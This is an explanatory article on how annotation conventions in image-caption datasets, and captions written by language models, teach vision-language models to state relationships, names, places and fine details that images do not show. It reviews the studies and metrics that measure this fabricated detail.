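# How Caption-Writing Conventions Teach Vision-Language Models to Assert Unseen Details

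## What does it mean for a caption to assert something unseen?

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image, usually with text, and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and tell blind users what is in front of a camera. Much of this ability comes from captions, the written descriptions that accompany images in training data. Paid annotators write some of them, web users write others, and other models generate many more.

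Vision-language models often describe things the image does not show. Researchers call this hallucination. A plainer term is fabricated detail, meaning any statement in a model's output that the image does not support. The captions used in training are one of several possible causes. Caption writers follow conventions, some written down and some habitual, about what belongs in a description. These conventions can allow a guess about two people's relationship, a fact the writer knew from elsewhere, or a detail too small for the model to make out. A model that learns to reproduce such captions may make similar statements about new images without any basis for them.

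### From image to text

Most current vision-language models have three parts, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of lists of numbers, one list for each small patch. A projector (also called a connector, adapter or merger) converts each list into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question as if they were all text, and produces an answer one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time.

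Some newer models drop the encoder and feed raw image patches to the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that these models needed more computation than models with encoders to reach the same performance on images at every scale they measured. They project that the gap will close considerably later for captioning than for science and mathematics images.

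Images lose detail on the way to the language model. Widely used encoders such as CLIP learn by matching images with texts, and according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), they keep high-level meaning but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. Compression removes more detail. The open model Molmo2 (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a large image with up to eight overlapping crops during training and shrinks the image if eight are not enough. It then pools each two-by-two block of patches into a single vector. A detail that a person can easily see in the original file may therefore never reach the language model. A model's perceptual limit is the finest detail it can reliably extract from an image.

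### Where captions enter training

Captions enter training at two main stages. In pretraining, developers use large numbers of image-text pairs to connect the encoder to the language model and to build general visual ability. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example answers.

Training details vary by model. The Qwen Team (2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*) first trained only Qwen3-VL's projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and related data, and then trained all three parts on about a trillion tokens of mixed material. It then fine-tuned the model, distilled from stronger models, and applied reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues devoted 60% of Molmo2's pretraining mixture to captioning. They trained the model on about four passes through a collection of dense captions that annotators had spoken aloud. Dense captions are long descriptions meant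 to cover everything in the image. The fine-tuning mixture also included captions.

Both stages typically use the same kind of objective. *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) credits its popularity to LLaVA, an early open model. In the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid x_i, q_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $q_i$ the question or prompt, $a_i$ the answer in the dataset, and $p$ the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss falls as $p$ rises. Nothing in the formula refers to whether $a_i$ is true of $x_i$, so if the dataset's caption contains "a mother", training makes "a mother" more probable for that image whoever the woman is.

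*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, by Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, reviews 314 papers and describes the main aim of recent captioning systems as imitating human behaviour. These systems are therefore meant to reproduce whatever people habitually put in captions, including unseen details.

### Five captions of one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a woman standing on a lawn with an infant in her arms, and trees and a bench behind her. The woman is Anna, the infant is her sister's son, and the place is a park in Lisbon, but nothing in the frame establishes any of that. Five people caption it:

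- A woman in a green coat holds an infant on a lawn, with trees and a bench behind her.
- A woman holds an infant, perhaps her own child, on a lawn.
- A mother holds her baby in a park.
- Anna with her nephew in Lisbon.
- A woman holds an infant; her wristwatch shows ten past four.

The caption with the green coat describes only what is visible. Each of the others adds unseen detail, meaning anything a caption states that the model cannot determine from the image. These additions fall into three kinds.

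"Mother" is inferred content: the writer saw a woman holding a baby and concluded the rest. Inference as such is no fault. "Park" is also an inference, from grass, trees and a bench, and few readers would object to it. The trouble starts with unwarranted inference, where the visible evidence does not justify the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion happens to be true. "Perhaps her own child" draws on the same cues as "mother" but carries a hedge, wording that marks the statement as uncertain. (The phrase "unwarranted inference" also appears in Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, who apply it to something narrower: what happens when a description contains finer objects than the vision encoder can ground.)

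"Anna", "nephew" and "Lisbon" are outside knowledge, meaning the writer learned them from somewhere other than the picture. Berger and colleagues draw a related distinction between specific captions, which identify the Great Pyramid of Giza by name, and generic ones, which mention a pyramid. They add that a caption's quality depends on its purpose and context. Anna's name is reasonable in a family album, for example. Automated pipelines can also add outside knowledge at scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a captioning model that rewrites web captions using the original text found with each image, so a name or place in that text can end up in the new caption.

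If a model cannot resolve the watch face, the time on the wristwatch is beyond its perceptual limit. Unlike "mother" and "Lisbon", the time is visible to people, so a second annotator who zoomed in would confirm it and an ordinary quality check would pass the caption. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, in which a human caption of a Las Vegas monorail mentions three limousines parked under the track. A small model could not reliably answer questions about the number and type of those cars, so the researchers' method changed "three limousines" to "vehicles". The line between what people and models can see is not always clear, though. Zhai and colleagues found that some objects labelled in one widely used dataset were hard even for people to locate, because of their size, the image resolution or something blocking the view.

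### True, supported, perceptible

Whether a caption is true, whether the image supports it, and whether a particular model could determine this are separate questions, and the answers differ among the five captions.

| Caption | True? | Supported by the image? | Could this model tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green coat, lawn, trees, bench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Perhaps her own child" | Yes, as a possibility | Yes, as a possibility | Yes, as a possibility |
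| "A mother" | No, she is the aunt | No | No |
| "Anna with her nephew in Lisbon" | Yes | No | No |
| Watch at ten past four | Yes | Yes | No |

If Anna had been the infant's mother, "a mother" would have been true but just as unsupported. Research terms partly reflect this distinction between truth and support. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic object hallucination, where a caption contains an object that is definitely absent or wrong, from extrinsic object hallucination, where the image can't confirm that the object exists. Neither category covers the watch, which anyone can verify from the image.

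The column on what the model could tell depends on both the caption and the model, so a sentence that suits one model may assert more than another can tell. Yanuka and colleagues test this by having a language model write questions that the caption answers. The vision-language model answers each question several times, and the question's difficulty is the share of wrong answers. In their illustration, the model identifies the monorail in six tries out of ten, a difficulty of 0.4, and counts the limousines correctly in four out of ten, a difficulty of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the monorail is known to the model and the number of limousines is unknown. Raising the threshold makes the test more lenient because more questions count as known, although the paper's example for a threshold of 70% has this backwards. The three small models they tested shared a core of unknown questions, and each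 had others of its own.

A model can, however, answer correctly without using the image. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues tested a large language model with an added vision encoder on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark built around images, but withheld the images. It still got 42.3% right, compared with 12.2% for random guessing and 56.8% with the images. A stricter version of the probing test would therefore also ask every question without the image.

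A true caption can therefore still teach a model to fabricate. If no information about the watch face reaches the language model, it cannot connect the words "ten past four" to anything in the image. It can only learn that captions of people with watches sometimes give a time. Zhai and colleagues propose that the same thing happens with objects in general. When the encoder fails to ground an object in a training caption, they suggest, the model associates the object's name with other words instead of with image features, and later fills in such objects by guessing. If they are right, checking a dataset for errors would not stop the model from inventing times, because the caption contains no error.

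### What a model's outputs imply about honesty

An "honesty norm" is the standard, implied by a model's outputs, for when it may assert something, when it must hedge and when it should say it cannot tell. Suppose a model captions a hundred photographs of women holding infants, with no sign of how they are related. If ninety captions contain an unhedged "mother", then under the model's honesty norm, a woman holding an infant is enough evidence to assert that she is the mother. A model that writes "a woman" in ninety captions and "perhaps the mother" in ten has a stricter norm.

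None of this requires a model to hold beliefs or intend to mislead anyone, since imitating the training captions could produce either pattern. A set of captions implies an honesty norm in the same way, so researchers can compare the training captions with the model's outputs.

### Counting fabricated detail

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two forms:

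$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The original definition of $\text{CHAIR}_s$ counts sentences, since captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long. Recent work such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) counts whole captions. Suppose a model captions four photographs and mentions twelve objects in all. Its caption of Anna's photograph mentions a dog and a frisbee that are not there, and everything else is correct. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 2/12, or 17%, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/4, or 25%. If the dog and the frisbee had been in different captions, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ would still be 17%, but $\text{CHAIR}_s$ would double to 50%.

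CHAIR scores are hard to compare across captions of different lengths. Zhai and colleagues report a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 1.4% for the model InstructBLIP when its captions averaged about two words. Under their own protocol, which elicits captions of around 100 words and uses GPT-4 to match objects, the score was 72%.

CHAIR has a more basic weakness in measuring unseen detail. It covers 80 types of object and maps related words onto them, so that "player" becomes "person". It either maps a word like "mother" to "person", which it marks correct if the image shows a person, or ignores it. It also ignores names, relationships, places and the time on a watch. The list of objects that count as present comes partly from human captions of the same image, so it can include objects that an annotator merely assumed were there.

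Factuality and coverage measure more than whether the objects a caption names are present. Factuality is the share of a caption's statements that are true of the image, and coverage is the share of the image's content that the caption conveys. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) scores factuality by having GPT-4o split a caption into single statements, so "a house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes one statement about the roof and one about the chimney. GPT-4o then judges each statement against the image and a human reference caption. Suppose Anna's photograph also contained a blue bicycle, and a model captioned it "A mother holds her baby in a park beside a red bicycle". The statements are that a woman holds a baby, that she is its mother, that they are in a park, that there is a bicycle, and that the bicycle is red. Three of the five are true,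 so the caption's factuality is 60%. Its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is zero because every object it names is in the photograph.

If the writer of the reference caption had also put "a mother", the judge would probably accept the statement and factuality would rise to 80%, so an annotation convention can affect the measurement as well as the training. The judge also makes mistakes. In a validation test, accurate human captions scored only 62.8, while captions with an invented object added scored 52.3, those with altered relations 51.9, and those with altered attributes 60.9. Accurate captions correctly scored highest, but the scores are too low to take literally, and a wrong colour or material barely lowers the score. Differences between systems on the same test are more reliable than any single score.

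Researchers have scored coverage in two ways. Lee, Yoon and colleagues wrote about 50 multiple-choice questions per image and had a language model answer them from the caption alone. Yanuka and colleagues split the reference caption into statements and counted how many the generated caption entailed. A caption has 40% coverage if four of ten questions are answerable from it, or if it entails four of ten reference statements.

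Factuality and coverage should be read together, because a model can avoid errors by leaving almost everything out. In Lee, Yoon and colleagues' comparison, Idefics2-8B had the highest factuality, 85.2%, but a coverage of 13.4%. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean of the two scores, which for 60% and 40% is 48%. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached a factuality of 79.2% and a coverage of 72.5% with a simple prompt, so the judge rejected about one statement in five.

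This scoring handles hedges badly because it requires every statement to be either true or false. With "perhaps her own child", a judge has to choose between scoring the claim that the child could be hers, which is true, and the claim that the child is hers, which is false.

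## What are annotators told to write, and what do they write?

Dataset creators usually publish at least part of their instructions to annotators. Several of these instructions cover names and a few cover speculation, but they give very little guidance on what to do when unsure. Habits that no instruction covers show up only in the captions, which researchers have done far less to quantify.

### One-sentence captions

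COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, gathered just over a million captions for it from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most images received five captions, each from a different person. Workers saw each image with seven instructions. Four told them to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, write at least eight words, and not begin with "There is". The other three limited speculation and outside knowledge by telling workers not to describe things that might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, not to describe what a person might say, and not to give people proper names.

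None of the seven rules covers emotions, relationships, occupations, gender or doubt. "A mother holds her baby in a park" has exactly eight words and breaks no rule. "Anna with her nephew in Lisbon" is too short and names a person, but a longer caption could mention Lisbon because the naming rule applies only to people. A worker could write "perhaps her own child", though nothing in the instructions suggested it.

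Workers seem to have followed the rule on names. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, found no proper names in the COCO captions they analysed. So a short, explicit prohibition can work, which makes COCO's lack of one for relationships or gender more significant.

Chen and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of how annotators choose words, and it contains a revealing assumption. Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator uses a word, such as "elephant", when the thing it refers to is in the image. The model sets the probability of using the word when the thing is absent to zero. Now take one new caption and compare it with $k$ existing captions of the same image. If the new caption uses the word, each existing caption that also contains it counts as one match. If no existing caption contains it, that counts as one miss.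 The expected precision, meaning matches as a share of matches and misses together, is

$$H_p = \frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)^k}$$

With four existing captions, a word that half of annotators would use has a precision of 97%, and a word that one in ten would use has a precision of 38%. In this model, annotators never mention something that isn't there, so a low score means only that the other annotators left the word out. Chen and colleagues call this assumption a simplification, and report that the curve matches the observed agreement reasonably well. But agreement can't test the assumption, because two annotators who both guess "mother" agree just as well as two who both see an elephant.

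Flickr30k, another widely used collection, has more than 30,000 images with five crowdsourced captions each, and its creators relied on a similar assumption. For Flickr8k, which forms part of it, they asked annotators to describe the people, objects, scenes and activities in a picture without telling them where it came from. They concluded that the descriptions contained only what people could get from the image. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, calls this an untested assumption. Withholding the context keeps out unseen details such as Anna's name, but annotators can still guess that she is the infant's mother.

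### Captions that nobody commissioned

Conceptual Captions consists of 3.3 million images scraped from the web, each paired with its alt text, which screen readers read aloud in place of the image. The people who wrote this text were running websites rather than annotating a dataset, and they had no common instructions. Wang and colleagues describe its quality as highly variable and cite a caption that promises a recipe to please the whole family. *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) mentions alt text that consists only of a location, such as "Europe", or of a camera model. Both are outside knowledge that a vision-language model has little chance of recovering from most photographs.

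Conceptual Captions cleaned its text automatically, in part by replacing named entities with general labels, so an actor's name became "actor". This removed the names but left some of the outside knowledge in place. A photograph of a woman at a party doesn't show that she acts for a living, but the original writer knew it, and the cleaned caption still asserts it. Even without names, a model trained on such captions can learn to write "actor" for people who resemble her or stand in front of a similar background.

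### Instructions for dense captions

The creators of dense-caption datasets want far more detail, and they have made quite different choices about where it may come from.

*DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) pairs about 15,000 photographs with descriptions that average 136 words. Annotators first noted the main features of an image, then turned the notes into a draft, and finally expanded the draft. The features include objects, their attributes and positions, counts, written text, lighting, camera angle, and "world knowledge", such as recognising One World Trade Center in a view of New York.

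The researchers deliberately brought in outside knowledge at several steps. They encouraged annotators to identify unfamiliar objects with Google Image Search. Baldridge wrote notes for many images before the final stage, some explaining what a confusing picture showed, such as dinosaur tracks, and others supplying facts that annotators would have struggled to verify. The team also used annotators based in the United States for the final stage, because most of the scenes were American and these annotators would know the background. These steps should make the descriptions more accurate, but they also mean that an accurate description is no evidence that the writer, or a model, could have produced it from the image alone.

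Onoe and colleagues estimate that 76.2% of the descriptions contain world knowledge, averaging two items per description. They used a language model for the classification and warn that it may have made errors. The category includes things an informed viewer could recognise by sight, so the share of descriptions with facts no viewer could get from the picture is probably lower.

DOCCI also has the wristwatch problem, because Baldridge photographed many clocks and the annotators had instructions to report the time shown, which a given model may be unable to read. Guesses about relationships should be rare, because Baldridge avoided photographing faces and the team blurred those they found. People appear mainly as statues, shadows or hands. Annotators still make inferences about objects. One describes a brick by the front tyre of an old Chevrolet as "keeping the car in place", a reasonable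 conclusion about the brick's purpose.

Garg and colleagues wrote much stricter guidelines for ImageInWords, a set of 9,018 descriptions that average 217 tokens. They told annotators to include only what they could deduce from visual cues, and to favour precision. Annotators were not to guess a person's gender, identity, ancestry, origin, sexuality or religion. For occupations that people associate with one gender, such as nurse or construction worker, they were to state the person's gender if they could clearly deduce it.

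The same guidelines ask annotators to describe the image's overall mood and to use local names for clothing and food, such as "kimono" or "dosa". The request for mood is hard to reconcile with a rule about visual cues, since two people can find the same empty street peaceful or bleak. Annotators could also receive information from outside the image, such as a painting's title. One published description places a fountain at the Hundertwasser House in Vienna, a location readers can confirm only if they know the building.

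The ImageInWords guidelines address uncertainty through small rules for particular cases. Annotators may name a font if they are confident about it, and should leave out a garment's size unless they can verify it visually. In both cases, annotators who are unsure should omit the detail. Annotators still hedged, as in a description of a toy bicycle where they wrote that it was unclear whether a wooden frame behind it belonged to a mirror or a window.

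Garg and colleagues report that, despite the guidelines, annotators tended to use somewhat subjective language, including adjectives that the visual cues did not support. The researchers gave feedback on specific descriptions and say that quality improved considerably, but they give no count from before or after the feedback.

ImageInWords compared its finished descriptions with DOCCI's on 100 DOCCI images. Human raters judged the ImageInWords description better on hallucination for 47% of the images and DOCCI's better for 12%, with no difference for the other 41%. This is some evidence that a strict process reduces fabricated detail, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because ImageInWords annotators also started from a model's draft and revised each other's work in several rounds.

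PixMo-Cap has much lighter instructions. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to describe images aloud for at least 60 seconds, later raised to 90. The annotators answered seven questions: what the image is at first glance, what objects it contains and how many, what the text says, where the objects are, what subtle details are noticeable, what is in the background, and what the style and colours are. People give more detail when speaking than when typing, and a recording shows that they did not paste in a model's answer. The dataset has 712,000 images, with captions that average 196 words.

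None of the seven questions asks for or discourages guessing. The one about subtle details prompts annotators to describe what a model is least likely to be able to perceive. A minimum speaking time may also encourage guesses, because an annotator who has covered the obvious content of a simple picture still has to keep talking.

A text-only language model then turned the transcripts into written captions. It merged the transcripts when an image had more than one, and otherwise removed traces of speech from the single transcript and made its style uniform. This step could remove hedges, since "I think" and "maybe" can look like traces of speech, but some remain. Deitke and colleagues print eight randomly selected captions, and at least four contain a hedge: a boat is "seemingly wooden", a hotel "appears to be" five or six storeys tall, a phone is "likely" a customised Android, and some lights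 are "presumably" there to illuminate a billboard at night. Other guesses and facts appear without a hedge, such as one caption's claim that a man's photograph comes from a GoPro camera.

Eight captions are too few for an estimate, and there appears to be no published comparison of hedges before and after the clean-up. Molmo, the predecessor of Molmo2, was trained on this data. It also learned to reproduce the raw transcripts, so it could still have seen hedges that the language model deleted.

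The table compares the published instructions. "No rule" means the published instructions contain none, though annotators may have received further guidance in training or feedback.

| Dataset | Speculation | Names | Emotion | Past and future events | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | No imagined speech; otherwise no rule | No proper names for people | No rule | Prohibited | No rule |
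| Conceptual Captions | No common instruction | Software replaces them with labels | No common instruction | No common instruction | No common instruction |
| DOCCI | No rule; annotators may look things up | Wanted, for landmarks and other known objects | Not among the listed features | No rule | No rule |
| ImageInWords | Only what visual cues support | No guessing at people's identity; local names wanted for clothing and food | Mood of the image wanted | No separate rule | Omit some details unless confident |
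| PixMo-Cap | No rule | No rule | Not among the seven questions | No rule | No rule |

Some datasets explicitly collect inferences or feelings. Sherlock annotators mark a visible clue in an image and write what it suggests to them. ArtEmis annotators look at a painting, name the main emotion it evokes, and explain why. Both tasks make clear that the text goes beyond the image, so neither practice is a fault in the annotation. The risk arises if a developer later mixes this text with ordinary captions and drops the labels identifying it as inference or feeling.

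### When a language model writes the data

Language models also write a large share of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, and some of these models never receive the image. LLaVA's developers popularised this approach in 2023. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the COCO captions of an image and the names and bounding-box coordinates of labelled objects, and had it write conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions. They instructed GPT-4 to answer as though it were looking at the image and, for detailed descriptions, not to mention that its information came from captions and boxes.

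The LLaVA prompt for conversations told GPT-4 to write questions it could answer confidently and to avoid uncertain details. This should have kept out some wild guesses. But GPT-4 could judge certainty only from the captions, so if a COCO worker had written "a mother", the relationship would have looked certain. The restriction also left less room for examples in which the right answer is that the picture doesn't show what the question asks about.

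Deitke and colleagues used the same basic method for one part of their data. They gave a text-only model just the PixMo-Cap caption of an image and had it write both questions and answers, which produced 214,000 pairs for 165,000 images. If a caption contains the phrase "a mother and her baby", the model can write the question "Who is holding the baby?" with the answer "Her mother", so a passing word in a description becomes the correct answer to a direct question about a relationship.

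In another part of the data, annotators checked the answers. An annotator chose an image and wrote a question about it. A text-only model answered using a caption from another model and any text that character-recognition software had found in the image. The annotator could accept the answer or explain what was wrong and ask for a revision. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs that someone looking at the image had approved. The check helps catch plain errors, but it's weaker against plausible guesses, because an annotator who would have made the same guess has no reason to object.

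Deitke and colleagues made 2.3 million question-answer pairs about charts and documents. One language model wrote code that draws an image, and a second wrote questions and answers from the code without using the image. The second model had better information than any viewer, because the code contains the exact height of every bar in a chart, while a viewer may only be able to estimate it.

Other developers give the image to a stronger vision-language model and train on whatever it writes. Such captions can be good training material. When Deitke and colleagues replaced their human captions with GPT-4o's captions of the same images, the resulting model did well on both their captioning measure and their eleven-benchmark average. A developer who does this also adopts the other model's conventions about guessing and hedging. ImageInWords suggests how human reviewers can help. The draft caption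 for the toy bicycle described a basket of pink shells and a vase that added "a touch of intrigue". The annotators changed "shells" to "flowers" and deleted the phrase about intrigue.

### Unwarranted inferences in Flickr30k

Flickr30k offers the clearest example of what people write under light instructions. Van Miltenburg begins with a photograph of a young woman and a man with folded arms. One of its five captions describes a blond girl and a bald man standing inside looking at each other. The other four describe a boss scolding a worker, a manager discussing job performance, a boss criticising a "hot, blond girl", and employees of a company called Sonic talking about work. Nothing in the image establishes who manages whom or what they are saying.

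After looking through part of the dataset, van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences into six categories.

| Category | Examples from Flickr30k |
|---|---|
| Activity | Two people facing each other are discussing job performance |
| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people are African-American, wherever the photograph comes from |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man is fastening a climbing harness in order to have fun |
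| Relation | Adults near children are parents, small children are siblings, a man and a woman are lovers |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphic designer |

The categories differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. Spectators in a gym are probably watching a game, and many adults photographed with children are their parents, but nothing about a workshop suggests graphic design in particular. Yet all six kinds of caption have the same grammatical form as a description of something visible, so a model gets no signal that "parents" rests on weaker evidence than "two adults". Similar inferences appear in Dutch and German captions.

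Van Miltenburg worries that speculative captions can make the data consistently wrong, because annotators who share a stereotype will make the same guess. Earlier researchers had also noticed such captions, but worried that they made the data inconsistent. Two of the five captions for the office photograph independently describe the man as the woman's boss, and a third describes a manager talking to an employee. A quality check that keeps whatever most annotators agree on would tend to keep such guesses.

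Van Miltenburg found unwarranted inferences by browsing, so the study shows that each category exists but does not estimate what share of captions it affects. The analysis also leaves out judgemental words, such as "hot" in the caption above, and does not test whether annotators offer more explanations for surprising scenes.

Van Miltenburg counted only how often captions mention the ethnicity of babies. The dataset has 697 images with the word "baby" in a caption. Van Miltenburg classified the babies in 504 of them as white, in 66 as Asian and in 36 as black. At least one caption mentioned ethnicity in 5 of the images of white babies (about 1%), 3 of those of Asian babies (about 5%) and 4 of those of black babies (about 11%). These counts are small, and they show which characteristics annotators consider worth mentioning, not how often they make unwarranted inferences by adding details they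 could not see.

### Guessing a person's gender

Gender is the best-studied guess in COCO captions, partly because gendered words are easy to search for. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) gives examples of people whose gender the image does not reveal. One is a distant snowboarder with a covered face. Two annotators wrote "woman", two wrote "man" or "guy", and one wrote "snowboarder". Another is a person on a motorcycle who is too blurred to identify. Three annotators wrote "man", two wrote "person", and none wrote "woman".

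Annotators sometimes disagree about the gender of the person in an image. For COCO training images in which every caption describes a single person, Bhargava's counts add up to 615 images where at least one caption uses a male word and at least one uses a female word. All five captions use a male word for 5,058 images and a female word for 3,012. The 615 images include simple mistakes as well as guesses. In one, two annotators wrote "man" for a person carrying a surfboard who, according to Bhargava, is clearly a woman.

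Contradictions reveal only some of the guessing, because annotators who make the same guess don't contradict each other. The motorcyclist, for example, would not be among the 615. Bhargava's impression is that annotators assume a person is male much more often than female, but Bhargava notes that this is hard to quantify because someone would first have to identify the images in which gender is impossible to determine.

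The contradictory images offer an indirect measure of how often annotators mistake a person's gender. In 77 of them, four captions have a female word and one has a male word, and in 47, four have a male word and one has a female word. If the majority is right, annotators mistook a woman for a man about 26 times for every thousand images with unanimously female captions, and a man for a woman about 9 times for every thousand with unanimously male captions. That fits a tendency to assume "man", though it rests on only 124 images.

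Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used *REVISE*, their tool for finding biases in image datasets, to try to pick out automatically the images in which a person's gender can't be determined. They treated gender as unlikely to be identifiable if the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software found no face. Annotators had labelled 77% of such images in COCO male, and 69% of those in a random sample of 100,000 images from OpenImages, a dataset in which annotators label individual people and objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators seem to default to "male" when they can't identify the gender.

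The conclusion is plausible, but 77% probably overstates the habit because men are more common in COCO to begin with. In Bhargava's data, where at least four of the five captions give a gender and none conflict, about 65% of the images are of men. The two figures come from different selections of images, so the 12-point gap only roughly indicates how much the default adds. Face detection is also an imperfect test, since hair, build or clothes may reveal a person's gender even from behind.

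REVISE labels COCO images using a rule from an earlier study, which counts an image as male if at least one caption contains "man" and none contains "woman". One annotator's guess is therefore enough, even if the other four wrote "person". The 77% describes the gender assigned to images, and is little help in estimating how often an individual annotator guesses when "person" would have been safer. Nobody seems to have measured that for COCO.

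Gender labels also vary with the type of scene. In images where gender was hard to identify, male labels outnumbered female ones by 4.5 to 1 in outdoor transport scenes and by 2.9 to 1 around sports fields and parks, but only by 1.2 to 1 in shops and restaurants. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators infer gender from the surroundings. Some of the pattern may be accurate, because men also appear more often in COCO's outdoor scenes when their gender is clear. An annotator who writes "man" for every blurred motorcyclist might be right most of the time, but each of those captions would still be an unwarranted inference, and a model trained on them would learn to infer gender from the motorcycle.

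### The one direct count of inferred content

Gatt, Tanti and colleagues (2018) collected written descriptions of faces for *Face2Text* and asked directly how many contain inferred content. They showed volunteers close-up photographs of public figures and kept the instructions minimal to get varied answers. Volunteers were asked to describe only the face in the middle, without naming anyone they recognised, and could write up to 500 characters. They also saw four example faces with three descriptions each. By the time of the paper, 185 people had written 1,400 descriptions of 400 faces.

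One volunteer described a man's receding hairline, moustache and double chin. Others wrote that the same man was dedicated to his work or struggling with an administrative problem, and one wrote only "criminal".

Eight members of the research team then read the descriptions next to the photographs and answered yes-or-no questions about each. Among the descriptions related to the image, they found physical attributes in 85%, references to emotion in 44%, and elements "inferred but external to the image" in 46%.

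The last figure is less reliable than the other two. On a shared set of 20 descriptions, the researchers agreed closely about emotion (Fleiss's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but much less about inferred elements (0.48). Some counted nationality and age as inferred and others did not. In discussion afterwards, some regarded age as a physical feature because a face shows it, while others thought a viewer has to infer it.

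The 46% figure also shouldn't be applied to ordinary captions. A close-up of a face contains few objects or actions to describe, so a volunteer with space left has to turn to character, mood or profession. The volunteers had no stated purpose or reader, and the example descriptions may have encouraged them to speculate. They may also have recognised some of the public figures and used what they knew without naming them. COCO's workers had whole scenes to describe in a sentence or so, which probably left less room for this kind of comment.

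There appears to be no equivalent figure for COCO, Flickr30k, DOCCI, ImageInWords or PixMo-Cap. To produce one, researchers would need a rule for borderline cases such as age, and a way to separate harmless inferences, like "park" for a lawn with trees and a bench, from unwarranted ones.

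## When does cultural or contextual knowledge belong in a caption?

What counts as an unwarranted inference depends partly on what the viewer knows. One Flickr30k photograph shows the back of a street organ, a large mechanical instrument on wheels, in a Dutch shopping street. All the Dutch annotators who described it recognised a street organ, and so did two German annotators. English-speaking annotators called it a "yellow truck", a "strange looking wood trailer" and an "unusual looking vehicle". The Dutch captions are more informative without being guesses, because anyone familiar with street organs can recognise one.

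### Recognition and speculation

The example comes from van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*. Seventy-two crowd workers wrote 10,070 Dutch captions for 2,014 Flickr30k images, five per image. The task closely followed the one used for the existing English and German captions, and asked for one complete but simple sentence per image. The paper then compares the three languages on 1,014 of the images, with 5,070 captions in each language. Because the images are the same, any difference between captions must come from what people noticed, knew or chose to mention. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) also relies on this advantage.

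Annotators' knowledge clearly affected some captions. Three Dutch workers recognised Paris in a photograph of the Tuileries Garden or named a monument in it. No German or American worker did, and one American thought it showed the Washington Monument. Two American workers recognised a Denver Broncos jersey that no Dutch or German worker identified. For each of the seven pictures of American football, at least one Dutch worker wrote "rugby", and for each of the three pictures of rugby, at least one American wrote "soccer" or "football". Annotators who don't recognise something sometimes use a vague term and sometimes name the nearest thing they know.

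The same study found speculation in all three languages. Workers often described a woman with an infant as the mother. In one photograph, Dutch, English and German workers all suggested that an older woman was the grandmother. One German worker described two flight attendants in trouser suits as well-dressed lesbians. Van Miltenburg and colleagues don't count such captions, so we can't tell from the study how common speculation is in each language. They also chose the examples about familiarity by inspecting the data, and they call their explanations hypotheses that still need experiments.

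"Street organ" and "grandmother" both go beyond colours and shapes. Someone who knows street organs can check the first label against the picture, but knowing about grandmothers doesn't help to check the second, because an older woman holding an infant looks much the same whether she is a relative, a neighbour or a nanny.

### The case for including cultural knowledge

A caption that leaves out details requiring cultural knowledge can be accurate and still omit what matters most. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) examines 100 captions from the two models that scored best on photographs taken by visually impaired people. About a third (31% for one model and 33% for the other) were accurate but generic, missing details such as the name of a symbol, the identity of a cultural figure or the presence of a non-English script. A blind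 person who photographs a religious statue may already know that it is a statue and want to know whom it depicts.

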